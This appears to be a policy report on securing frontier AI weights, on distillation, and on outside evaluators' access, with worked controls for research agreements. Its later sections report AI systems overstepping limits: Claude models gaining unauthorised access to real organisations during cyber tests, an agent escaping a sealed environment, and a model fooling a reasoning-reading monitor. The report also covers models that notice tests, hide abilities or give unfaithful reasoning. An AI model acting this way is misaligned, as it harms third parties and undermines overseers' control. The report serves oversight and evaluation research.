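The SL5 Standard is the most detailed public plan for withstanding attacks by the most capable states. Its first version is a preliminary draft dated March 2026. It comes from the task force that Thiergart co-leads, which includes security engineers from frontier laboratories. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, so it repeats entries from the catalogue and adds guidance for AI. It covers 43 controls in 10 families. A developer would also need most of the controls in existing government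 standards for secret systems, which later versions will map to SL5.

Under the draft, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated groups of machines, not the protected areas inside a chip described above. Training and all other work that reads the weights directly happens in these groups. Each Weight Enclave is at a single site, runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. Anything above the limit has to leave on encrypted drives. Researchers and AI agents can try out new code more freely elsewhere on the network.

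The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

| Area | Main requirements | Why they come first |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Shielded rooms, normally without windows; double-door entrances that stop one person following another in; no wireless devices | A developer cannot easily add them to a finished data centre |
| Hardware | Chips with their own identity keys, memory that the server cannot read, encrypted links and protection against tampering | Chip makers have to include them before a design goes to the factory |
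| Staff | Five levels of vetting; entry without an escort only at the highest level, and always in pairs | Building a vetting system takes time, and may require help from governments |

Staff at every level complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The developer interviews people at the top two levels and their referees, and rescreens everyone every 13 to 18 months, with people at the highest level rescreened most often. Thiergart and colleagues concede that a private company can find out only a limited amount about an employee. They therefore want two people to approve every operation on the weights, at least one of them from the highest level.

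The task force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. This assumes that chip makers will deliver the security features in time, and that private vetting will be good enough or governments will help. It also assumes developers will find better ways to detect hostile material hidden in training data, which Thiergart and colleagues call an open research problem. The limit on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the results researchers need to take out.

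The target may also be too late. The draft is written mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating AI research. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic thinks its own models might reach that point in early 2027. A laboratory could therefore need SL5 a year or more before it becomes available.

### Whether anyone would accept SL5

Sceptics doubt that any set of measures could stop a leading state that made one model its top priority. They also expect companies to reject the isolation and supply-chain rules and adopt weaker substitutes under the same name. The second worry seems well founded, because the draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question how much assurance that gives compared with government accreditation.

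The restrictions would also slow research. Engineers could not write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, because somebody would have to test and sign each program first. Training one model across several sites might become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that developers could carry updates between sites on encrypted drives once a day. For some kinds of training, an exchange that takes seconds over a network would then take a day.

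A developer might also have to give up customers. RAND's SL5 isolates the weights except for copies that serve users, but the new draft bans all connections to outside networks. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a developer could keep serving a model at SL5. The draft answers that a model able to automate research would earn its developer more through the developer's own research than through sales. That may be true of one exceptional model, but it would not justify applying SL5 to a company's ordinary products.

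Supporters reply that security doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Thiergart argues that it can delay attackers and make attacks much more expensive, and that developers should make their systems radically simpler so that there is less to attack. The task force is also asking laboratories to prepare for SL5, not to work under it now. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, which could address the parts that companies cannot manage alone, such as vetting.

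The reply is convincing about preparation, because a company can ask chip makers for better security and reserve a suitable building without slowing its current research. If it never needs them, it will have lost some money. The reply is less convincing about the switch, because the company would have to accept the slowdown just as its models became most valuable, and its competitors might not do the same.

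### Distillation: copying through the front door

Securing a model's weights cannot prevent distillation, because distilling a model requires only its answers, which are available through the service the owner built for customers.

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google reported the same month that somebody had sent its Gemini model over 100,000 prompts designed to draw out its reasoning. These accusations come from companies with a commercial interest, and outsiders cannot inspect the records behind them. They also don't establish how much of the rival models' ability came from distillation.

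Anthropic's figures show why distillation is hard to stop. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the campaign collected about 64 gigabytes, which the example service sends in less than two days. Accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A quota low enough to stop the campaign would also have blocked many honest customers.

Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details, near-identical prompts and coordinated timing. Zero data retention makes these patterns harder to find. As with identity checks, most of the flagged accounts may be legitimate. If a service has 5 million legitimate accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, a detector that flags 1% of the legitimate accounts and 90% of the fraudulent ones would flag 50,000 and 21,600 respectively. Closing every flagged account would harm customers more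 than asking for proof of identity, although some honest people would fail that check or refuse it.

Many developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or only the final answer, because the full reasoning makes especially good training material. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the reasoning for a different purpose, to reduce the data that leaves a Weight Enclave. In both cases, honest users lose a way to check how the model reached its answer.

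Distillation defences also depend on ordinary security. In RAND's example, an attacker steals an employee's login and resets the counters that limit a customer's use. Know-how can also leak without the weights, and RAND's later report finds it far harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

According to Brown and colleagues, models distilled through an API typically perform much worse than the original, but a poor copy could still be dangerous if it kept the one ability that mattered. How likely this is depends on which answers the distiller can get from its accounts. On an ordinary account, blocking classifiers stop most answers about building exploits, so those answers never become training data. On an account in one of the offensive cybersecurity tiers, the distiller can collect thousands of such answers. Quotas make the most sense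 on those accounts, where they also burden honest users less, because the owner already knows who the users are and can raise the limit when a project needs it.

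## Deciding how much access outside researchers need

An owner that has worked hard to protect its model's weights will not want to give them to every researcher who asks. Most researchers don't need a copy, but many need more access than a customer gets, and how much more depends on what they want to find out.

Evaluators usually describe access by its depth. With black-box access, they can send the model requests and see its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token. White-box access gives them full use of the internals, including the freedom to fine-tune the model in any way. An owner can provide even white-box access through an interface, while keeping the weights on its own servers.

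### Starting from the research question

| Question | Outputs | Internals | Documents | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Answers and reasoning from a version that does not refuse | Token probabilities | System prompt (the owner's standing instructions), available tools, the owner's own test results | To make dangerous requests and fine-tune the model |
| Do its safeguards hold? | Answers from the version customers use, with safeguards on and off | Scores from the blocking classifiers | List of safeguards, their error rates, known weaknesses | To attempt to get past the safeguards without losing the account |
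| How does it work inside? | Answers to compare with the internal activity | Activations (the numbers the model computes while answering) and the means to change them | Details of the training data and methods | To run experiments on the owner's machines |

The access outside researchers need depends on the question they are trying to answer, so the question should come first. For example, querying the API of the gene-therapy model that designs AAV variants would not tell an outside group whether fine-tuning would make the model work on a dangerous virus. To find out, the group needs permission to fine-tune the model, preferably on a harmless virus that differs from AAV about as much as the dangerous one does.

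### Model, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. It divides the information into training data, the set-up in which customers use the model, the owner's evaluations, and safeguards.

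More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator with only a few days can get steadier results from token probabilities than from the same number of sampled answers. But Charnock and colleagues think black-box tests would rarely find a backdoor left by training (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), even if the evaluator had the whole training dataset.

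They combine the three into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access to the model, its training checkpoints and versions without refusals; visible reasoning; a switch for the classifiers | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks tokens; token probabilities; classifier responses | Full access to activations and gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the result); fine-tuning towards any goal; direct tests of the classifiers |
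| Information | Topics in the training data; system prompt and tools; statements about internal tests; safeguards and their performance | Settings of the deployed system; detailed test methods | Detailed contents of the datasets; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

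The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. It mentions three standards a developer might use: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and treat AL1 as the minimum under the Code. Their interpretation is unofficial, and they acknowledge that others could read the Code differently and that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

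The labels are also imprecise. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as "minimal information", yet it includes the performance figures and design of the safety filters, which they class as substantial in their own taxonomy. AL2 requires no more information about training data than AL1. An owner that claims to have given AL2 access should therefore also list what it provided.

### What shallow tests miss

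A black-box test shows only what the model did on the prompts the evaluator tried. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. A service that receives a million similar requests would give a dangerous answer about 1,000 times.

Token probabilities can reveal such an answer without repeated sampling. If the answer consists of three tokens, each with a probability of 10% given the ones before, the model will produce it 0.1% of the time, and the evaluator can calculate this from a single pass. This works only if the evaluator knows which answer to look for. It is also harder with models that reason at length before answering, because the answer's token probabilities depend on the reasoning.

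Safeguards can completely hide a model's ability, as they did for ordinary users in Anthropic's test of its cybersecurity tiers. An evaluator with a customer account would have learned that the safeguards worked on those prompts, but nothing about what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

Visible reasoning helps an evaluator tell whether a model could not do a task or chose not to. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. But the reasoning can leave out things that influenced the model's answer. When Anthropic put hints in test questions that year, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them in only about 25% of the cases where it used them. An evaluator who finds dangerous reasoning therefore has good evidence of a problem, but finding only innocent reasoning is weaker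 evidence that there isn't one.

Fine-tuning has the best experimental support as a way to uncover hidden abilities. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained language models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting was enough. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the models in which it was best hidden. Altering the models' activations failed even on the multiple-choice questions, so deeper access does not always produce better results. The researchers hid these abilities on purpose, and abilities hidden for other reasons might be easier or harder to find.

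Che and colleagues (2025) tested models whose makers had tried to remove harmful knowledge. They used five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model's activations or weights. Fine-tuning undid leading "unlearning" methods within 16 small updates to the weights. The success of attacks on activations or weights also helped predict how well new prompt attacks would work. An evaluator who can alter a model's activations or weights can therefore estimate what outsiders with only a customer account might eventually discover.

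These experiments used open-weight models, mostly much smaller than frontier models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The evidence still justifies giving evaluators a version of the model without refusals and the ability to fine-tune it, at least when they are measuring a dangerous capability. The case for giving them access to activations and gradients rests more on the need to study how the model works, including whether it recognises that it is being tested.

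That last question arose with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, found low rates of deception but worried that the model had noticed the tests. When Anthropic's own researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with noticing, some kinds of misbehaviour increased moderately. An evaluator with only black-box access could not have run that experiment.

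Even deep access does not guarantee that test results will hold in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results apply outside the settings tested.

### A week or a month

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, though elsewhere they give the period as one week. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. On time alone, this evaluation therefore fell well short of AL1.

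Suppose an evaluator needs three days to prepare a test and two to run it. With five days, the evaluator could run the test only once, and a technical fault would leave it with no result. With 20 days, it could run the test eight times, or use some of that time to design a better one. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have to rely on existing tests. More time can also allow evaluators to correct an overestimate of the danger.

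The model may change during those four weeks, leaving evaluators with results for a version that customers never use. Evaluators can instead start with an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final version. OpenAI gave outside assessors access to both versions of its o3 model, according to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

### What evaluators have received

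Evaluators have been asking for deeper access since at least GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became the non-profit METR. The team said it would have to test the final version of GPT-4 and do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

By 2026, some evaluators saw much more than a finished model's answers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer provided its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. Access to internal models matters because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The developers decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

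Outside researchers have also continued to test models before release. METR published summaries of its evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes testing GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage and comparing it with pre-release checkpoints. Checkpoints can help researchers find out when a worrying behaviour appeared during training, which they can't learn from the finished model alone.

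METR has also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In March, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring. Another did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, in work published in October. They found new vulnerabilities in both systems. This work requires access to a company's internal systems, and a model's weights would be little help.

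Some reviews involve no new tests. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees to help it review a report on the risk of sabotage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a later Anthropic report, notes that that report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff use the models. Reviewers can find weak reasoning and missing evidence this way, but they mostly work with what the company has chosen to collect.

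### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, so they can study how it trains, uses and monitors its models. They can also follow up on things they had not known to ask about.

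The investigation of July's Hugging Face break-in showed that outside researchers could miss things on a short visit. They had six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers described the agents' work as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

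Anthropic and OpenAI have carried out their promises differently. The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with METR to OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, the best documented of OpenAI's four. The details of the METR arrangement come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| | Anthropic and METR, announced 15 October | OpenAI and Apollo Research, announced 16 November |
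|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company hardware and office space | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models could covertly subvert OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams can use | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
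| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | No veto over findings; narrow redactions that METR may dispute publicly | Redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all the evidence about its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders can instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Some evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

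The consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, is in a more awkward position. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. That seems right, because a firm that hopes to keep a large client has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, however much access the firm has.

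ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, of OpenAI's other three assessors, METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) and the research group Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. The third, Goodfire, which studies models' internals, will monitor and debug training runs. This would be an early example of outsiders using white-box methods on a closed frontier model. But the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

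Critics say that OpenAI has not given anyone the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

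Employees may also hesitate to speak. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether silent staff have no concerns or are afraid to raise them.

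OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. The published terms support his conclusion, since an employee would not normally need permission to discuss work with a colleague. Anthropic's terms for METR come closer, although the ban on seeing the architecture could hinder some research on the model's internals.

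### Independent academics

Few academics will work inside a developer's offices. OpenAI and Anthropic both run researcher access programmes, which mainly provide free API credit. This helps university groups that cannot afford thousands of queries, but they usually still face refusals and classifiers and cannot see the model's internals. That is less than AL1 access, which includes versions of the model without refusals.

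Researchers who study model internals therefore mostly use open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project funded by the US government, runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers read and change the activations remotely. A developer could offer something similar for a closed model, but it would also have to stop users from reconstructing the weights.

Academics also need the model to stay the same. Suppose one group finds that a model refuses 60% of dangerous requests, and another repeats the test six months later and gets 75%. If the developer has updated the model between the tests, nobody can tell whether the first result was wrong. Charnock and colleagues add that continued access to old versions makes it harder for developers to report only their best results. An owner can date each version, record its settings, and keep retired versions available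 to approved researchers. It should not leave them open to everyone, since their safeguards may be out of date.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation. It also recommends sharing the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. Researchers can cite the standard when negotiating access, but they and developers can still disagree about how much is enough. The access levels help because they let both sides name specific permissions.

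The Forum recommends letting evaluators fine-tune a model if its users can. That rule is too narrow for a model that somebody might steal, because a thief could fine-tune it even if users can't. If the owner's security plan assumes that theft is possible, at least one trusted evaluator should test what the model could do after fine-tuning.

Researchers who test safeguards may also lose their accounts or face legal action, because most developers' terms forbid attempts to get around those safeguards. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has directed prosecutors not to use the main computer-crime law to charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy does not bind companies, and it is unclear whether getting a chatbot to give harmful advice counts as security research.

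Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for outside researchers in 2024. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from closure, for example by letting an independent body approve researchers in advance. Advance approval addresses the objection that any attacker could claim to be doing research. It would be reasonable to require this approval for every test involving dangerous biology. Neither protection gives researchers deeper access, but without them fewer people will use the access they have.

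### Secrecy and staff time

Developers object that deeper access exposes trade secrets and information that would help attackers. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes the resulting stalemate, in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators then lack the information they need to do their job.

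Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can keep the weights on their own servers, let evaluators read documents on site, and issue temporary accounts limited to what each evaluator needs. They consider AL2 clearly within reach of frontier companies. Their evidence is mostly that other industries use similar precautions, which makes the claim plausible but doesn't show how much risk remains. They also suggest that because companies volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the drawbacks. This argument is weaker because the companies mostly volunteered for shallower access than Charnock and colleagues recommend.

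Outside evaluations also take up employees' time for setting up accounts, answering questions and supervising the work. Standard procedures and a single point of contact would reduce the load. If each 20-day evaluation takes half of one employee's time, four evaluations would use 40 working days, or about two months of one person's work. A company with thousands of employees can spare that time before a major release, but a university laboratory with five members might not be able to.

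A small laboratory can save time by asking outside researchers a narrower question rather than giving them less access. The owner of the AAV model could invite one outside group to spend a month fine-tuning the model on a harmless virus, using the laboratory's own computers. The group would need little more than the model, the training code and a description of the data, and the result would help determine whether the model belongs at level 3 or level 4.

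## Setting the terms of a research collaboration

After approving a research project, a model's owner has to agree with the researchers on who may log in, for how long, what they may take away, and what each side does if something goes wrong. The most detailed public guide to these terms comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues published RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix and a table of controls. The matrix rates the security risks of each kind of access.

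### RUSI's matrix

Each row of the matrix is a kind of access, and each column is a way it could lead to harm. A dash means RUSI gave no rating.

| Access to | Theft | Recon-struction | Manip-ulation | Safety bypass | Weapon-isation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
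| Internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings, such as the system prompt | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
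| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Theft includes distillation as well as copying the weights. Reconstruction means learning enough about how the owner made the model to build a similar one. Manipulation is a lasting change to the model, such as a hidden trigger. Weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, is an outcome that the other risks can lead to. Lingering access is access that stays open after the authorised period. (RUSI's text counts six kinds of access in one place and seven in another, but the matrix has eight rows.)

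A rating is high if an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access, medium if the access meaningfully helps, and low if it helps only indirectly. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much harm the model could do, so fine-tuning a harmless model gets the same ratings as fine-tuning a dangerous one. An owner therefore has to read the matrix alongside its own rating of the model.

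RUSI developed the matrix in three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier laboratories. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them. Google, which funded the project, has an interest in the result because outside evaluators test its models. The matrix covers the risks of granting access but not those of refusing it. This omission may suit a developer, although Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions.

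The dashes in the matrix, which mark missing ratings, are its least reliable part. Hurel and colleagues write that lingering access makes threats worse for every kind of access, yet three rows have no rating for it. Someone who can still read a model's internals a month after a project ends is a risk. The matrix also covers only closed frontier models, so the owner of a specialised biological tool has to adapt it.

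### Thirty days of fine-tuning

Suppose a university team wants to fine-tune a restricted language model for 30 days to find out how easily somebody could undo its refusals in biology. This is AL2 access on the scale in the previous section. The team needs to change and prompt the model, but not to read the weights, see the training data or log into the servers. If the developer offers fine-tuning through an interface, only two of the eight rows apply.

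Fine-tuning belongs in the row for changing a model's internals, which RUSI considers the riskiest. It has four high ratings:

- Manipulation: somebody could plant a hidden trigger in the model. This matters most if other people later use the altered copy.
- Safety bypass: fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals, which is what the team wants to study.
- Weaponisation: if the experiment succeeds, it produces a model that will help with dangerous work.
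- Lingering access: if an account still works on day 31, whoever controls it can continue altering the model.

The evidence is stronger for some of these risks than others. For manipulation, Hurel and colleagues cite experiments with hidden triggers and poisoned training data. For lingering access, their real-world example is a folder that an Anthropic contractor left open to anyone, with no sign of misuse. The high rating still seems right, because closing an account on time takes almost no effort.

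The next step is to choose controls. The table gives the most relevant ones from RUSI's list, with those responsible in the column headings.

| Risk | Technical (developer) | Procedural (both) | Contractual (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass (high) | Fine-tuning inside a sandbox | A fixed period for testing; a procedure for reporting flaws | Responsible-disclosure agreement |
| Weaponisation (high) | Access limited to what the project needs | Vetting of the team | A deadline in hours for reporting dangerous abilities; legal protection for good-faith research |
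| Lingering access (high) | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular checks of who has access; an exit checklist | An end date; a search for dormant accounts |
| Theft (medium) | An environment that prevents export | Session logs and reviews of them; screening of staff | Destruction of data afterwards |
| Stolen credentials (medium) | Physical security keys; minimum permissions | Security training; monitoring for unusual activity | Notice of breaches; a security assessment before access begins |
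| Accidental exposure (medium) | Tools that stop data leaking out | Instructions for handling unexpected discoveries | Notice of incidents |

RUSI lists no controls for manipulation, despite the high rating. The developer can fill this gap by giving the team a separate copy of the model, keeping a digital fingerprint of the original, and never using the altered copy in a product. A hidden trigger would then affect only the experiment.

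Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control, and both sides responsible for nearly all other controls. Shared responsibility is risky in a contract because each side may assume that the other is doing the work, so the agreement should split each shared duty and assign each part to a named person.

### From the first check to the closed account

For the university project, the duties might look like this:

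| When | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | Check the team's devices, storage and staff screening | The university supplies evidence; the developer assesses it |
| Before access | List everyone who will use the model, with no shared accounts | The lead researcher |
| Day 1 | Issue individual accounts and security keys that expire on day 30 | The developer |
| Days 1 to 30 | Keep the model in an environment that blocks export, and inspect results before they leave | The developer |
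| Days 1 to 30 | Log every session and fine-tuning run, and ask about odd ones | The developer keeps the logs; the lead researcher explains |
| Within 24 hours | Report a lost key, a breach or an unexpectedly dangerous ability | Whoever discovers it |
| Day 30 | Close the accounts and delete the fine-tuned copies | The developer |
| Day 30 | Delete or return any restricted data the team holds, and confirm this in writing | The lead researcher |
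| Day 31 | Test that the old accounts no longer work | Somebody at the developer who did not close them |

The 24-hour limit is a suggestion, since RUSI lets the parties agree on the number of hours. A short deadline makes sense for a lost key because the developer can cancel the key in minutes. For a scientific finding, the team should be able to report a suspicion first and confirm it later.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a theft that nobody notices. A 30-day key stolen at a random moment will work for another 15 days on average. If the developer replaces keys daily, the average falls to 12 hours, unless the thief can also steal the replacements.

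Researchers need to keep some of the model's answers to support their results. Hurel and colleagues propose a strict ban on "distillation-style" logging, but a vaguely worded ban could stop honest researchers from keeping proper records. The agreement should state how many transcripts the team may keep, where, and for how long.

### Tests that reached real companies

Disclosures of security incidents severely tested RUSI's framework within months of its publication. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests meant to involve only fictional ones. Irregular, a security-testing company, had built the test environments. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also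 ran the environment in a case that Meta disclosed, and Google confirmed a case in September.

The Anthropic tests went wrong in several ways at once:

- The environments had live internet access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew.
- Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but did not limit where they could look for their target.
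- In one scenario, the fictional target shared its name with a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check for this but missed the match.
- Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Reviewing a sample of runs was unlikely to reveal that models had reached real organisations. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which this had happened. A random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them. Time was also short, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

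Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and Irregular attributes the matching name to human oversight. But both companies are describing their own mistakes. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, and the terms of that agreement are a useful model for other collaborations. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR, and the two can agree to extend the initial eight weeks.

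The models' behavior also contributed. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to misread evidence that they were on the real internet. This weakens the view that better paperwork alone would have prevented the incidents. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

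RUSI's matrix barely covers this kind of accident. The row for tools and outside connections has no rating for weaponisation or accidental exposure, and RUSI uses "accidental exposure" to mean leaks of information about the model, not harm to strangers. Hurel and colleagues mention model misbehaviour but deliberately focus on what people do, maliciously or by mistake. They also assign every technical control to the developer, whereas here the evaluator had built the environment. These choices were understandable in May, before any of the incidents was public, but an agreement written now needs further duties.

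Most of the duties below come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes what the company now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The checks on names come from Irregular. The first and last duties, and the division of responsibility, are inferences from the cases.

| Duty | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
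| Record whether the environment can reach the internet, and confirm it in writing | A named person on each side |
| Check the isolation before every evaluation; allow a connection only to the model's API; keep API keys outside | Whoever runs the environment |
| Let the model try to escape first, without internet access and under close supervision | Whoever runs the environment |
| Check that the task can be solved and that fictional names match nothing real | Whoever designs the test |
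| Put targets, permitted actions and network limits in the prompt | Whoever writes the prompt |
| Monitor the model live and stop any run that leaves its scope | Whoever runs the environment |
| Warn outside organisations that a test has affected | One party, chosen in advance |

The prompt should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If a claim turns out to be false, a model may conclude that whatever it has reached is part of the simulation. An instruction still applies even if the environment is misconfigured.

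Isolation matters most, but it has drawbacks and can fail. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. The UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its tests, and the model took unauthorised actions online. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. Live monitoring is therefore necessary even when the environment seems secure.

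The monitor should also check what a model does, because the model's written reasoning can be misleading. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three main incidents, the live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A separate monitor, which reads reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 case because it judged from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic ran these tests on incidents it already knew about, so they don't show how well the monitors would handle new ones.

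The cases also complicate the usual rule that researchers should destroy their data when a project ends. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, in stored transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, perhaps nobody would ever have known about it. In the university project, the developer should delete the fine-tuned models promptly but keep the logs for perhaps a year, with restricted access. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident, which would save the two sides from negotiating during an emergency.

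Notifying outsiders needs similar planning. Anthropic identified its first three incidents by Friday 24 July and told Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, though it could not immediately reach one of them. RUSI's notice clauses don't specify who should warn organisations that have no part in the contract. Those organisations have the most to lose from a delay, since they may not know that anyone has been in their systems.

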